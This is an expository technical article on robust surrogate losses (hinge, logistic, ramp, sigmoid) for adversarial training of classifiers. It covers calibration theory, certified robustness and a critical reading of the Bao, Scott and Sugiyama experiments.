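# Robust surrogate losses for adversarial training: the ramp and sigmoid losses and their role in certified robustness

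## Robust error, margins, surrogate losses and certificates

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, and a change to an image that is too small for a person to see can change the network's answer. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) mentions a traffic sign that a network misreads because of a small advertising sticker. A classifier is adversarially robust when no small change to its input can change its answer.

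The share of inputs that fail this test gives a training algorithm no gradient to follow, so engineers minimise a surrogate loss instead. The usual surrogates (the hinge, logistic and cross-entropy losses) are convex and grow without limit as the classifier becomes more wrong. The ramp and sigmoid losses are bounded by 1. They attract interest because a guarantee that holds for convex losses in ordinary classification fails against an adversary, and because the ramp loss appears in several proofs that a classifier is reliable. However, a bounded loss must flatten somewhere, and training gets no gradient there.

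### Robust error and the worst-case margin

Any claim about robustness needs a limit on the adversary. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change the adversary may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes. Li, Xie and Li (2020) illustrate these norms in *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* for an input with two coordinates, where the region open to the adversary is a circle, a square or a diamond respectively. They also assume the adversary knows the network's architecture and every parameter. Work on images often uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The adversary may then change each colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

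The robust error is the probability that some perturbation within radius ε makes the classifier wrong, and robust accuracy is one minus this error. Leaving the input unchanged counts as a perturbation, so the robust error is never smaller than the ordinary error. The gap between the two is still wide. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, reports robust accuracies of 27% to 64% on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, for models that classify 82% to 94% of the unaltered images correctly.

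With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a classifier f gives each input x a score f(x) and predicts the sign of the score. The margin is the label times the score, y·f(x). A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a large positive margin means the score is far from changing sign. With more classes, the margin is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The worst-case margin is the smallest margin over all perturbations of x within radius ε. The classifier is correct on all of these perturbations exactly when the worst-case margin is positive. The robust 0-1 loss is 1 if the worst-case margin is zero or negative and 0 otherwise, and the robust error is the average of this loss over the data.

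The same reduction works for any loss φ that never rises as the margin grows. The largest value of φ that the adversary can produce equals φ at the worst-case margin, and Awasthi and colleagues use this equality throughout. They call a loss evaluated at the worst perturbation a supremum-based loss, and adversarial training aims to minimise it.

For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x whose weight vector w has ℓ2 length 1, the worst-case margin can be computed without a search. If the adversary adds a vector δ of length at most ε, the margin becomes y(w·x) + y(w·δ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is at least −ε, and it equals −ε when δ = −εyw. The worst-case margin is therefore the original margin minus ε, so the classifier fails exactly when its original margin is at most ε. The robust 0-1 loss is thus the ordinary 0-1 loss with its step moved from 0 to ε. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama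 (2020) base their whole analysis on this identity in the corrigendum to *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*.

For example, let w = (0.6, 0.8) and ε = 0.1, and take two points with label +1. The point (0.3, 0.15) has margin 0.3. The worst perturbation moves it to (0.24, 0.07), where the margin is 0.2, so it is still classified correctly. The point (0.15, −0.05) has margin 0.05, so it is also classified correctly, but the same perturbation moves it to (0.09, −0.13), where the margin is −0.05, so the classifier is not robust at this point.

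A threshold of ε on the margin is meaningful only when the length of w is fixed. For weights of any length ‖w‖, the worst-case margin is the margin minus ε‖w‖, so doubling the weights doubles both the margin and the adversary's effect but leaves the decision boundary unchanged. The adversary's effect also depends on the norm that bounds the perturbation. Against ℓ∞ perturbations, it is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which for w = (0.6, 0.8) and ε = 0.1 is 0.14, compared with 0.1 for ℓ2 perturbations.

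A neural network offers no such formula, and its worst-case margin has to come from a search. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out adversarial training as two nested problems:

minimise over the parameters θ: the average over the data of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is an attack that searches for the perturbation of each training input with the highest loss L. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs. The attack used was projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point within the radius and repeatedly steps in a direction that raises the loss, returning to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the region.

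This search is not guaranteed to find the worst case. Mądry and colleagues tested it by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They inferred that an adversary who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better, but conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. The experiment cannot detect points that gradient methods miss.

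### Four losses, and where they go flat

The robust 0-1 loss has a graph made of two flat pieces and a jump. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent never gets moving, as Frank (2025) points out in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*. Cleverer algorithms offer little hope either. Minimising even the ordinary 0-1 loss is NP-hard, which means that nobody expects a method that handles every large case in reasonable time. Hence the surrogates. Writing α for the margin, the main ones are:

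- the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − α), which support vector machines minimise;
- the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−α)), which logistic regression minimises;
- the ramp loss of width ρ, also called the ρ-margin loss, φ_ρ(α) = min(1, max(0, 1 − α/ρ));
- the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(α)).

Cross-entropy is the usual training loss for neural networks with many classes. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write it as log(1 + Σ exp(f_i − f_y)), where f_y is the true class's score and the sum runs over the other classes. With only two classes, this is the logistic loss of the margin.

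The table gives the value and then the slope of each loss at five margins, from badly wrong (−2) through barely right (0.05) to comfortably right (2). The second row is the robust 0-1 loss of a linear classifier with unit weights at ε = 0.1.

| Loss | α = −2 | α = −0.5 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.3 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1; 0 | 1; 0 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 |
| Robust 0-1, ε = 0.1 | 1; 0 | 1; 0 | 1; 0 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 |
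| Hinge | 3; −1 | 1.5; −1 | 0.95; −1 | 0.7; −1 | 0; 0 |
| Logistic | 2.127; −0.881 | 0.974; −0.622 | 0.668; −0.488 | 0.554; −0.426 | 0.127; −0.119 |
| Ramp, ρ = 1 | 1; 0 | 1; 0 | 0.95; −1 | 0.7; −1 | 0; 0 |
| Ramp, ρ = 0.2 | 1; 0 | 1; 0 | 0.75; −5 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 |
| Sigmoid | 0.881; −0.105 | 0.622; −0.235 | 0.488; −0.250 | 0.426; −0.244 | 0.119; −0.105 |

The ramp loss of width 1 is the hinge loss capped at 1, so the two agree at every positive margin and differ on mistakes. At margin −2, the hinge loss is 3 with a slope of −1, and the example influences the parameter update as strongly as any other. The ramp loss there is 1 with a slope of exactly 0, so the example has no influence on the next training step. This flattening is called saturation. The sigmoid loss saturates more gradually. Its slope at −2 is less than half its slope near 0, and at −10 it is about −0.00005. The slope of the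 logistic loss instead approaches −1 as the mistake gets worse.

Saturation helps when a badly misclassified example is an outlier or carries a wrong label, which is why statisticians used truncated losses long before anyone worried about adversaries. But it also prevents the network from learning from ordinary examples that it happens to get wrong before training, and this can stall the training of real networks. Narrowing the ramp makes this problem worse. At ρ = 0.2, only examples with margins between 0 and 0.2 affect training, and the gradient of the loss with respect to each one's margin is five times as large as at ρ = 1.

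Papers write the ramp in two ways, and the difference causes confusion. Bao and colleagues use a ramp of fixed width 2 and slide it sideways by a shift τ, which replaces the margin α by α − τ:

min(1, max(0, (1 − α + τ)/2)).

This falls from 1 at α = τ − 1 to 0 at α = τ + 1. At τ = 1 the expression inside is (2 − α)/2 = 1 − α/2, so the loss equals φ_ρ with ρ = 2. At any other τ it matches no φ_ρ, because φ_ρ always starts to fall at margin 0 and ρ changes only the width of the ramp. The sigmoid loss can be shifted in the same way, to 1/(1 + exp(α − τ)).

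The shift matters because it breaks symmetry. A loss φ is symmetric when φ(α) + φ(−α) is the same for every α. The unshifted sigmoid is symmetric, with a sum of 1, and so is the fixed-width ramp at τ = 0, but φ_ρ is not. For φ_1 the sum is 2 at α = 0, 1.7 at α = 0.3, and 1 from α = 1 onwards, so scores near zero have a higher expected loss than large ones when both labels are equally likely.

### Calibration and consistency

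Swapping one loss for another is harmless only if a classifier that does well on the surrogate also does well on the loss that people care about. The simplest place to check is a single input. Suppose its label is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. A classifier that gives it the score α has an expected loss of

C(η, α) = η φ(α) + (1 − η) φ(−α),

which is the conditional risk. At η = 0.7 the hinge loss gives a conditional risk of 1.4 for the score −1, 1 for the score 0 and 0.6 for the score +1, which is the minimum. The minimiser has the right sign. The best that any score of zero or below can achieve is 1, so a classifier that answers wrongly stays at least 0.4 away from the optimum. Under the sigmoid loss the conditional risk sinks towards 0.3 as the score grows and never gets there, while the best score of zero or below gives 0.5. The gap is 0.2, and again only positive scores come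 close to the optimum.

Calibration generalizes this property. A surrogate is calibrated for a target loss if, for every input, every η and every tolerance t > 0, there is some δ > 0 such that any classifier whose conditional surrogate risk is within δ of the minimum has conditional target risk within t of the minimum. The target can be the ordinary or the robust 0-1 loss.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) showed in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that a convex loss φ is calibrated for the ordinary 0-1 loss exactly when it is differentiable at 0 and has a negative slope there. The "if" direction follows from the slope of the conditional risk at score 0, which is (2η − 1)φ′(0). When η is above one half, this slope is negative, and a convex function with a negative slope at 0 takes its lowest values at positive scores. The hinge and logistic losses both meet the condition.

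Bartlett and colleagues give a convex, decreasing surrogate loss that fails because it is not differentiable at 0. It equals exp(−2α) for α ≤ 0 and exp(−α) for α > 0. When the label is +1 with probability η = 0.4, the lowest conditional risk is 1, at a score of exactly 0. A classifier with a score of 0.001 is therefore almost optimal for the surrogate, but it predicts +1 and is wrong 60% of the time, whereas predicting −1 would be wrong 40% of the time.

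They also bounded a classifier's excess error (the amount by which its error exceeds the best possible) in terms of its excess surrogate loss. For the hinge loss, the excess error is at most the excess loss. For the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − α)², it is at most the square root of the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.01 guarantees only that the excess error is at most 0.1. The sigmoid loss is not convex, but it is also calibrated for ordinary classification, and the excess error is at most twice the excess sigmoid loss.

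Convex losses can make optimization easier. If the score is linear in the parameters and the loss is convex in the score, the average loss over the data is convex in the parameters, so every local minimum is global. In 2006 Bartlett and colleagues wrote that convex methods had largely displaced neural networks. Neural networks have since largely displaced convex methods, and training a deep network is a non-convex problem whatever the loss, so this argument is weaker than it was. Convex losses are still a good practical choice because they do not saturate on misclassified examples.

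Convex losses can be calibrated for ordinary classification because calibration imposes no condition at η = 1/2, where both labels are equally likely and every score gives the same expected error. Under adversarial perturbation, a score close to 0 is an error for either label, so calibration requires scores away from 0 at η = 1/2, and convex losses fail this condition.

Calibration concerns one input at a time, whereas training minimises an average over many. The corresponding property for averages is consistency, which means that any sequence of classifiers that brings the average surrogate loss to its lowest possible value also brings the target error to its lowest. These lowest values depend on the set of allowed classifiers, which might be all functions, all linear functions or all networks of a certain shape, so any claim of consistency has to specify the set. Some results also hold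 only for certain data distributions.

Minimizing the hinge loss can select a worse classifier when the set of classifiers is restricted, as a toy problem shows. Suppose the input is 1 with label +1 with probability 0.6, and 3 with label −1 with probability 0.4, and the only classifiers allowed are f(x) = wx. Any positive w misclassifies only the second input, for an error of 0.4, and any negative w misclassifies only the first, for an error of 0.6. The average hinge loss is 1 at w = 0, rises for positive w, and reaches its minimum of 0.8 at w = −1/3, so minimizing it selects the worse sign. The hinge loss is calibrated at each input taken alone, because wx can be any number there. But the two inputs share a single w, and changing w changes the second input's score three times as much as the first's.

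The sigmoid loss ranks these classifiers correctly. Its average approaches 0.4 as w grows and stays above 0.44 for every negative w. But gradient descent from w = 0 moves in the negative direction, because the average initially decreases that way, and stops near w = −0.63, at a local minimum where the error is 0.6.

With all functions allowed, the conflict disappears, since f(1) = 1 and f(3) = −1 give a hinge loss of zero. For the ordinary 0-1 loss and all measurable functions, calibration implies consistency. In general, this implication also requires Ingo Steinwart's minimisability condition. Roughly, the allowed set must contain classifiers that come close to the lowest conditional risk at all inputs at once. Awasthi and colleagues note that this condition often fails with an adversary, even with all functions allowed, because the perturbation sets of neighbouring inputs overlap.

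Consistency also guarantees only that the error approaches its minimum as the surrogate loss approaches its own. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) cautions that a classifier with a smaller surrogate loss than another may have a larger error. For example, a classifier with margin 0.1 on every input has an average hinge loss of 0.9 and no errors, while one with margin 1 on 90% of inputs and −1 on the rest has an average hinge loss of 0.2 and an error of 10%.

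### Surviving an attack and holding a certificate

Attacks give an upper estimate of robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower one. An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the prediction. Finding one shows that the classifier is not robust at that input, but an attack can miss perturbations that a better attack would find. Accuracy under attack, also called empirical robustness, can therefore be higher than robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate at that radius. An input's certified radius is a radius for which such a proof has been found.

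Certifying an input means showing that its worst-case margin is positive. A complete verifier can decide this for every input, but De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the problem is NP-complete, with a worst-case running time that grows exponentially with network size. Incomplete verifiers are faster. They compute a guaranteed lower bound on the worst-case margin, and if this bound is positive, the input is certified. A negative bound is inconclusive, because either the classifier is vulnerable at that input or the bound is too loose. The fastest incomplete verifier, interval bound propagation, passes a range of possible values for each coordinate through the network layer by layer and ends with a range for each score.

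Another approach is to build the network so that its scores cannot change quickly. A network has Lipschitz constant L if its score vector changes by at most L times as much as its input, with both changes measured in the ℓ2 norm. An input with a positive margin m then has a certified radius of m/(√2·L). The factor √2 arises because the margin is a difference of two scores, both of which may change. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule for networks with L = 1, where a margin of 0.6 is just enough to certify its largest test radius, 108/255 or about 0.42. For the two-class linear classifier with unit weights, the certified radius is the margin itself, and it is exact because any larger step straight toward the decision boundary changes the prediction.

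Lai and colleagues report both estimates for one CIFAR-10 network that classifies 81.1% of the unaltered images correctly. They attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

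At the largest radius, the true robust accuracy is between 40.4% and 62.6%. For more than a fifth of the test images, neither the attack nor the proof succeeded. The gap between the two bounds widens with the radius, and we can't tell from these numbers alone how much of it comes from a loose bound and how much from a weak attack.

Adversarial training minimises the loss at the perturbation an attack finds, which for a given loss and network is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Certified training minimises an upper bound that a verifier computes. De Palma reports that adversarially trained networks withstand attacks well but verifiers fail to certify them in reasonable time, while networks trained purely on the verifier's bounds are easy to certify but lose a good deal of accuracy on unperturbed inputs. The strongest recent methods combine the two losses.

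Some certificates are probabilistic. Li and colleagues allow for procedures that may wrongly certify a vulnerable input with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. Either kind of certificate covers only one input and its neighbourhood, so a certified accuracy of 40.4% applies only to the test images that were evaluated.

A different kind of guarantee bounds the probability of error on unseen inputs from the population that produced the data. The ramp loss suits this purpose because it is never below the 0-1 loss and never above the 0-1 loss with its step moved from 0 to ρ. Its population average is therefore at least the error rate, and because it cannot exceed 1, a rare, grossly misclassified example cannot make its average on a finite sample badly misleading. Lai and colleagues bound the population average of the multi-class ramp loss by its average on the training data, plus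 one term that grows with the richness of the set of networks and another that shrinks as the sample grows.

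## Linear classifiers: why the hinge loss fails and a shifted ramp loss passes

Bao and colleagues used the formula for a linear classifier's worst-case margin to work out which losses are calibrated for the robust error. In 2020 they reported at COLT, a conference on learning theory, that no convex loss is calibrated but some bounded losses are. Their proofs relied on a faulty definition of calibration, so in 2021 they rewrote the paper as a corrigendum. The main claims still hold, but far fewer ramp losses are calibrated than they first thought, and this changes how much the experiments can show.

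In their setting, every input lies within distance 1 of the origin, the adversary can move it by at most ε in the ℓ2 norm, and a classifier is a weight vector w of length 1 with no intercept. At an input x, the score w·x can take any value between −‖x‖ and ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the origin. If that distance is ε or less, every classifier fails at x, so none is better than another there. At any other input, the conditional robust error of a score α is

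- 1 if α lies between −ε and ε, because the adversary can cause a mistake whichever label turns up;
- 1 − η if α is above ε;
- η if α is below −ε.

The scores between −ε and ε form the non-robust band. When η = 1/2, the expected adversarial 0-1 loss is 1 for a score in the band and 1/2 for a score outside it, so a calibrated surrogate must give scores in the band a strictly higher expected loss than the best score outside it.

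### Why every convex loss fails

At η = 1/2, the conditional risk of a loss φ is half of the sum

S(α) = φ(α) + φ(−α).

This sum is even, meaning that S(−α) = S(α). If φ is convex, then φ(−α) is convex too, and so is S. The value of a convex function at a midpoint is at most the average of its values at the two ends, and 0 is the midpoint between α and −α. Therefore S(0) ≤ ½S(α) + ½S(−α) = S(α) for every α, so a score of 0 minimises the surrogate.

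A classifier whose w is perpendicular to x has a score of 0, which is in the middle of the non-robust band, so its excess surrogate risk at x is zero while its excess robust error is 1/2. Calibration therefore fails, because no δ > 0 is small enough that an excess surrogate risk below δ guarantees an excess robust error below 1/2. This argument relies only on φ being convex, so rescaling or shifting a convex loss does not help.

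The hinge loss fails because, at η = 1/2, every score between −1 and 1 has the same conditional risk. The losses at α and −α sum to (1 − α) + (1 + α) = 2, so a score of 0.05 does as well as a score of 0.8. The logistic loss fails more plainly. Its conditional risk is 0.693 at score 0 and rises to 0.813 at scores of 1 and −1, so its minimiser lies in the band.

The logistic loss also fails when the label is slightly predictable. The score that minimizes its expected value is ln(η/(1 − η)), which is 0.080 at η = 0.52. With ε = 0.1 that score is not robust, so the conditional robust error is 1, whereas any score above 0.1 would give 0.48. The same happens for every η between 0.475 and 0.525. For the squared loss (1 − α)², the minimizing score is 2η − 1, which stays within ε of zero until η reaches 0.55.

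The hinge loss fails only at η = 1/2, where both labels are equally likely. At η = 0.52, for example, its conditional risk is 1 − 0.04α, which is lowest at the largest available score, and that score is robust. Near η = 1/2, however, the hinge risk of this score is only slightly lower than that of non-robust scores. Take an input at distance 1 from the origin, with ε = 0.1. At η = 0.52, a classifier with a score of 0.1 has a hinge risk only 0.036 above the minimum, but its robust error is 0.52 above the minimum. At η = 0.501, the gap in hinge risk shrinks to 0.0018, while the gap in robust error is still 0.501. No single δ therefore works for all inputs.

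The same argument applies to adversarial training, because training a linear classifier with unit weights adversarially amounts to replacing φ(α) with φ(α − ε), which is convex whenever φ is. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2021) extended the impossibility to much larger sets of classifiers. The result holds for any set that contains the classifier that scores 0 everywhere and that, at some input, has one member that is robustly positive and another that is robustly negative. One-layer neural networks meet this condition, and so does the set of all functions, which is covered in a later section.

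### A test for bounded losses

A calibrated loss needs the sum S = φ(α) + φ(−α) to be higher inside the band than outside it. Bounded losses can meet this condition because, once φ(−α) reaches its maximum, increasing α further lowers φ(α) and leaves φ(−α) unchanged, so S falls.

The positive theorem of Bao and colleagues covers losses φ that are bounded, continuous and never increasing. It also assumes that φ(−α) > φ(α) for every α above ε and up to 1, and that the conditional risk is a quasi-concave function of the score at every η. A quasi-concave function has no dips: it may rise and then fall, but it never falls and then rises. On any interval, its lowest value is therefore at one of the ends. Every such loss is calibrated for the ordinary 0-1 loss. It is calibrated for the robust 0-1 loss exactly when

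φ(ε) + φ(−ε) > φ(α) + φ(−α) for every α with ε < α ≤ 1.

The proof starts with the case η = 1/2. Since S is even and has no dips, it never rises as α moves away from 0. The lowest conditional risk inside the band is therefore at score ε, and the lowest overall is at the largest available score, ‖x‖. Calibration requires S(ε) > S(‖x‖), and because ‖x‖ can be anything between ε and 1, S(ε) > S(α) must hold for every α in that range.

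For η above 1/2, every score up to ε is bad. The conditional risk still never rises with the score among nonnegative scores, and the advantage of ‖x‖ over ε is at least as large as it was at η = 1/2. The conditional risk of a negative score −a exceeds that of a by (2η − 1)(φ(−a) − φ(a)), which is never negative. Scores in the band therefore have a higher conditional risk than ‖x‖ by the test, and scores below the band do because φ(−a) > φ(a) there. The case of η below 1/2 is symmetric. This argument uses the absence of dips only at η = 1/2, and Awasthi and colleagues prove the same test under that weaker assumption.

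The table applies the test at ε = 0.1. A loss passes if its value at 0.1 is strictly greater than its value at every larger score up to 1. The ramp loss here has a fixed width of 2.

| Loss | S(0) | S(0.1) | S(0.3) | S(0.5) | S(1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | fails |
| Logistic | 1.386 | 1.389 | 1.409 | 1.448 | 1.627 | fails |
| Ramp, τ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | fails |
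| Sigmoid, τ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | fails |
| Ramp, τ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | fails |
| Ramp, τ = 1 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.85 | 1.75 | 1.5 | passes |
| Sigmoid, τ = 0.5 | 1.245 | 1.244 | 1.240 | 1.231 | 1.195 | passes |

The unshifted ramp and sigmoid losses are bounded but still fail, because they are symmetric. Their S is constant, so all scores tie, much as they do under the hinge loss.

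Shifting the ramp to the right breaks the tie, but the loss passes only for some values of the shift τ. For τ between 0 and 1, S stays flat at 1 + τ until α = 1 − τ, where φ(−α) reaches its maximum, and falls after that. The flat stretch must end inside the band, so 1 − τ can be at most ε. For τ above 1, both terms of S equal 1 until α = τ − 1, so τ − 1 can be at most ε as well. The ramp therefore passes when it starts to fall at a margin inside the non-robust band, which means τ lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε (0.9 and 1.1 for ε = 0.1). Bao and colleagues leave out the endpoints in their main text and include the lower one in an appendix, but both pass by their own test.

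The ρ-margin loss φ_ρ has no shift to adjust, and it passes when ρ > ε. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, for example, S is 1.8 at the edge of the band and lower at every larger score. If ρ is ε or less, the loss is already zero at score ε, so a larger score does not lower S. Awasthi and colleagues state the condition for linear classifiers as ρ > 1, but this looks like a slip, since their own test gives ρ > ε.

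Adversarial training with φ_ρ passes at any width because it shifts the loss by ε, which makes S equal to 2 throughout the band and less than 2 everywhere outside it. Papers call both φ_ρ and the unshifted ramp of width 2 the ramp loss, but adversarial training with the unshifted ramp gives τ = ε, which reaches the required range only if ε is at least 1/2.

The shifted sigmoid passes for every τ above 0, whatever ε is, because its sum S falls strictly as the score moves away from 0. But the test does not measure how strongly a loss favors robust scores. For an input at distance 1 with η = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, the gap between the conditional risk at the edge of the band and the risk at score 1 is 0.225 for the ramp with τ = 1, 0.025 for the sigmoid with τ = 0.5, and 0.00005 for the sigmoid with τ = 0.001. A sigmoid with a tiny shift is therefore calibrated, but its preference for robust scores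 is too weak to affect training in practice.

The strength of the ramp loss's guarantee depends on the input's distance from the origin. If x is at distance at least ε + r and τ is in the passing range, the excess robust error at x is at most 2/r times the excess ramp loss. At distance 1 with ε = 0.1, this factor is about 2.2. The factor grows without limit as the distance decreases toward ε, because even the best score is then barely outside the band.

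The corrigendum narrowed these ranges because the 2020 definition compared a classifier's conditional risk at x with the lowest conditional risk at any input. If x is at distance 0.3, its score can be at most 0.3. When a score of 1 at some other input has a lower risk, no classifier can come close to that minimum at x, so the old definition was automatically satisfied there. The resulting test compared S(ε) with S(1) alone and admitted every ramp shift between 0 and 2. The slides for Bao, Scott and Sugiyama's 2020 conference talk, *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, illustrated the theory with a ramp shifted by less than 1 − ε, and none of those shifts passes the corrected test.

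The corrigendum also withdrew a claim that calibration implies consistency. For linear classifiers it does not, as the next section shows.

### Symmetry helps with wrong labels and hurts with adversaries

People already used bounded losses to train on unreliable labels, where symmetry is the useful property. Suppose noise flips each training label with probability p. The expected loss at a margin α becomes (1 − p)φ(α) + pφ(−α). If φ is symmetric, so that φ(α) + φ(−α) = K for a constant K, this equals (1 − 2p)φ(α) + pK. For p below one half, the noise only scales the original loss down and adds a constant, so the same classifier minimises both. Bao and colleagues credit Aritra Ghosh and colleagues (2015) with showing that symmetric losses tolerate label noise in this way.

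No symmetric loss is calibrated for the robust error, because S(α) = φ(α) + φ(−α) is constant and every score therefore ties at η = 1/2. A user who faces both label flips and an adversary has to give up one guarantee, but a small shift does little harm under label flips. If labels flip with probability p, a shifted loss averages to (1 − 2p)φ(α) + pS(α). For the sigmoid with τ = 0.5, S varies by 0.05 between scores of 0 and 1. With p = 0.2, the unwanted pS term varies by 0.01 over that range, while the φ term varies by 0.15.

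### When no label is close to a coin toss

The case against convex losses depends on inputs whose labels are close to even odds. In the corrigendum, Bao and colleagues added a defense of convex losses that excludes those inputs by assuming Massart's noise condition, which says that |2η − 1| is at least some gap ξ > 0 at essentially every input. With ξ = 0.1, the more likely label has a probability of at least 55%.

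Under this condition the hinge loss, with any shift of zero or more, is calibrated for every ξ > 0. Because of the slope computed above, when η is above 1/2 the hinge risk of any bad score exceeds the lowest risk by at least (2η − 1)(‖x‖ − ε), and the condition keeps 2η − 1 at ξ or more. The logistic loss is calibrated when ξ > tanh(ε/2), because its best score ln(η/(1 − η)) then lies outside the band. This threshold is 0.05 for ε = 0.1 and 0.245 for ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.5, the more likely label therefore needs a probability above 62%.

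How much this helps convex losses depends on the data. Photographs that people label without hesitation probably satisfy the condition with a large ξ, and if so, the impossibility theorem is no reason to avoid the hinge loss. The reply also weakens the known advantages of the ramp. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues proved that calibrated losses are consistent for linear classifiers when some linear classifier has zero robust error and the surrogate meets a further condition. Zero robust error means that labels are certain, which is Massart's condition with ξ = 1. Bao and colleagues point out that convex losses are also consistent under these assumptions.

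The hinge loss's guarantee weakens as ξ shrinks, and the value of ξ is not apparent from the training data. A calibrated ramp loss does not require an assumption about ξ.

### The experiments

Bao and colleagues used two synthetic datasets in the plane, each with 500 training points and 500 test points. In twonorm, positive points scatter around (0.3, 0.3) and negative points around (−0.3, −0.3), with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate. In advnorm, the standard deviation is 0.142, and they relabel every positive point with x₁ + x₂ between 0 and 0.25 as negative. They report that the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 is the best robust linear classifier for both datasets.

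On advnorm with ε = 0.1, 1.2% of the points were within 0.1 of the decision boundary after training with a shifted ramp loss, against 10.4% with a shifted hinge loss. The hinge classifier made fewer ordinary errors. A boundary near the far edge of the relabelled strip gets the relabelled points right, but it passes along the side of the positive cluster, where an adversary can push many points across it. The two percentages leave out points that a classifier gets wrong by a wide margin, but Bao and colleagues report that the ramp classifier also makes fewer errors under attack.

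They then tracked 3,000 steps of gradient descent over 20 runs. The robust error approached the best possible on both datasets with the ramp and sigmoid losses, but not with the logistic loss. With the hinge loss, it came close to the optimum on twonorm but missed it on advnorm.

The hinge loss's success on twonorm is broadly consistent with the Massart result. The Massart condition does not strictly hold there, because η passes through 1/2 on the line between the clusters. It nearly holds, though, because η climbs from 10% to 90% across a strip about 0.05 wide, and only about 3 points in 100,000 fall in it. By the same reasoning, the logistic loss should also have done well, so calibration does not explain its failure.

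The hinge loss's failure on advnorm is more likely due to all inputs sharing one w than to a more gradual change in η around 1/2, the cause Bao and colleagues suggest. With a shared w, the hinge loss trades one group of points against another, as in the toy problem of the previous section. The dataset has no positive labels in the strip, so η is 0 there and jumps to more than 0.999 at the far edge. The gradual change comes from a kernel density estimate, which blurs the data. Its bandwidth, given in their appendix as 0.25, is wider than the clusters.

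On twonorm the best classifier's average margin is 0.6/√2, or about 0.424, so its shifted hinge loss averages 1 + τ − 0.424. Bao and colleagues list this average as 0.778, which implies a shift τ of about 0.2. The same calculation gives about 0.5 on advnorm. If the runs used these shifts, the ramp loss was not calibrated either. It was also half the shifted hinge loss at every margin between τ − 1 and τ + 1, and the listed averages for the ramp, 0.389 and 0.550, are half the hinge's 0.778 and 1.100. It is unclear why the two losses then led to different classifiers on advnorm.

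In the benchmark experiment, Bao and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish 0 from each of the other digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They first reduced every image to two numbers by principal component analysis. They used 14,000 images per pair of digits, split 4 to 1 into training and test sets, with 1,000 steps of gradient descent and 50 trials. The table gives the robust error at ε = 0.1 for the four losses, all with a shift of 0.5.

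| Pair | Ramp | Sigmoid | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 vs 1 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 8.7% | 32.1% |
| 0 vs 2 | 11.1% | 13.3% | 10.9% | 28.1% |
| 0 vs 3 | 10.7% | 12.6% | 12.0% | 30.7% |
| 0 vs 4 | 6.9% | 9.3% | 7.2% | 26.9% |
| 0 vs 5 | 23.3% | 34.0% | 23.3% | 26.9% |
| 0 vs 6 | 12.9% | 16.7% | 12.7% | 28.7% |
| 0 vs 7 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 9.0% | 30.2% |
| 0 vs 8 | 9.6% | 12.3% | 10.0% | 26.3% |
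| 0 vs 9 | 8.2% | 10.1% | 9.2% | 27.9% |

The ramp clearly beats the hinge on the pairs with 1, 3, 7 and 9, and leads by less than half a point on those with 4 and 8. The two tie on 0 vs 5, and the hinge leads by 0.2 points, about two standard errors, on the pairs with 2 and 6. Bao and colleagues conclude that non-convex losses, especially the ramp, outperform convex ones.

This is weak evidence for the theory, because the corrected theorem requires a ramp shift between 0.9 and 1.1 at ε = 0.1. The 2020 version allowed the shift of 0.5 used here. At inputs between 0.1 and 0.5 from the origin, this ramp gives every score the same conditional risk when η = 1/2, exactly as the hinge loss does. The ramp is half the shifted hinge loss until it saturates, at margins below −0.5, so the two losses differ in this experiment in how they treat mistakes. Where the ramp does better, it is probably because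 badly misclassified digits stop influencing it. This is the old argument for truncated losses and is unrelated to calibration.

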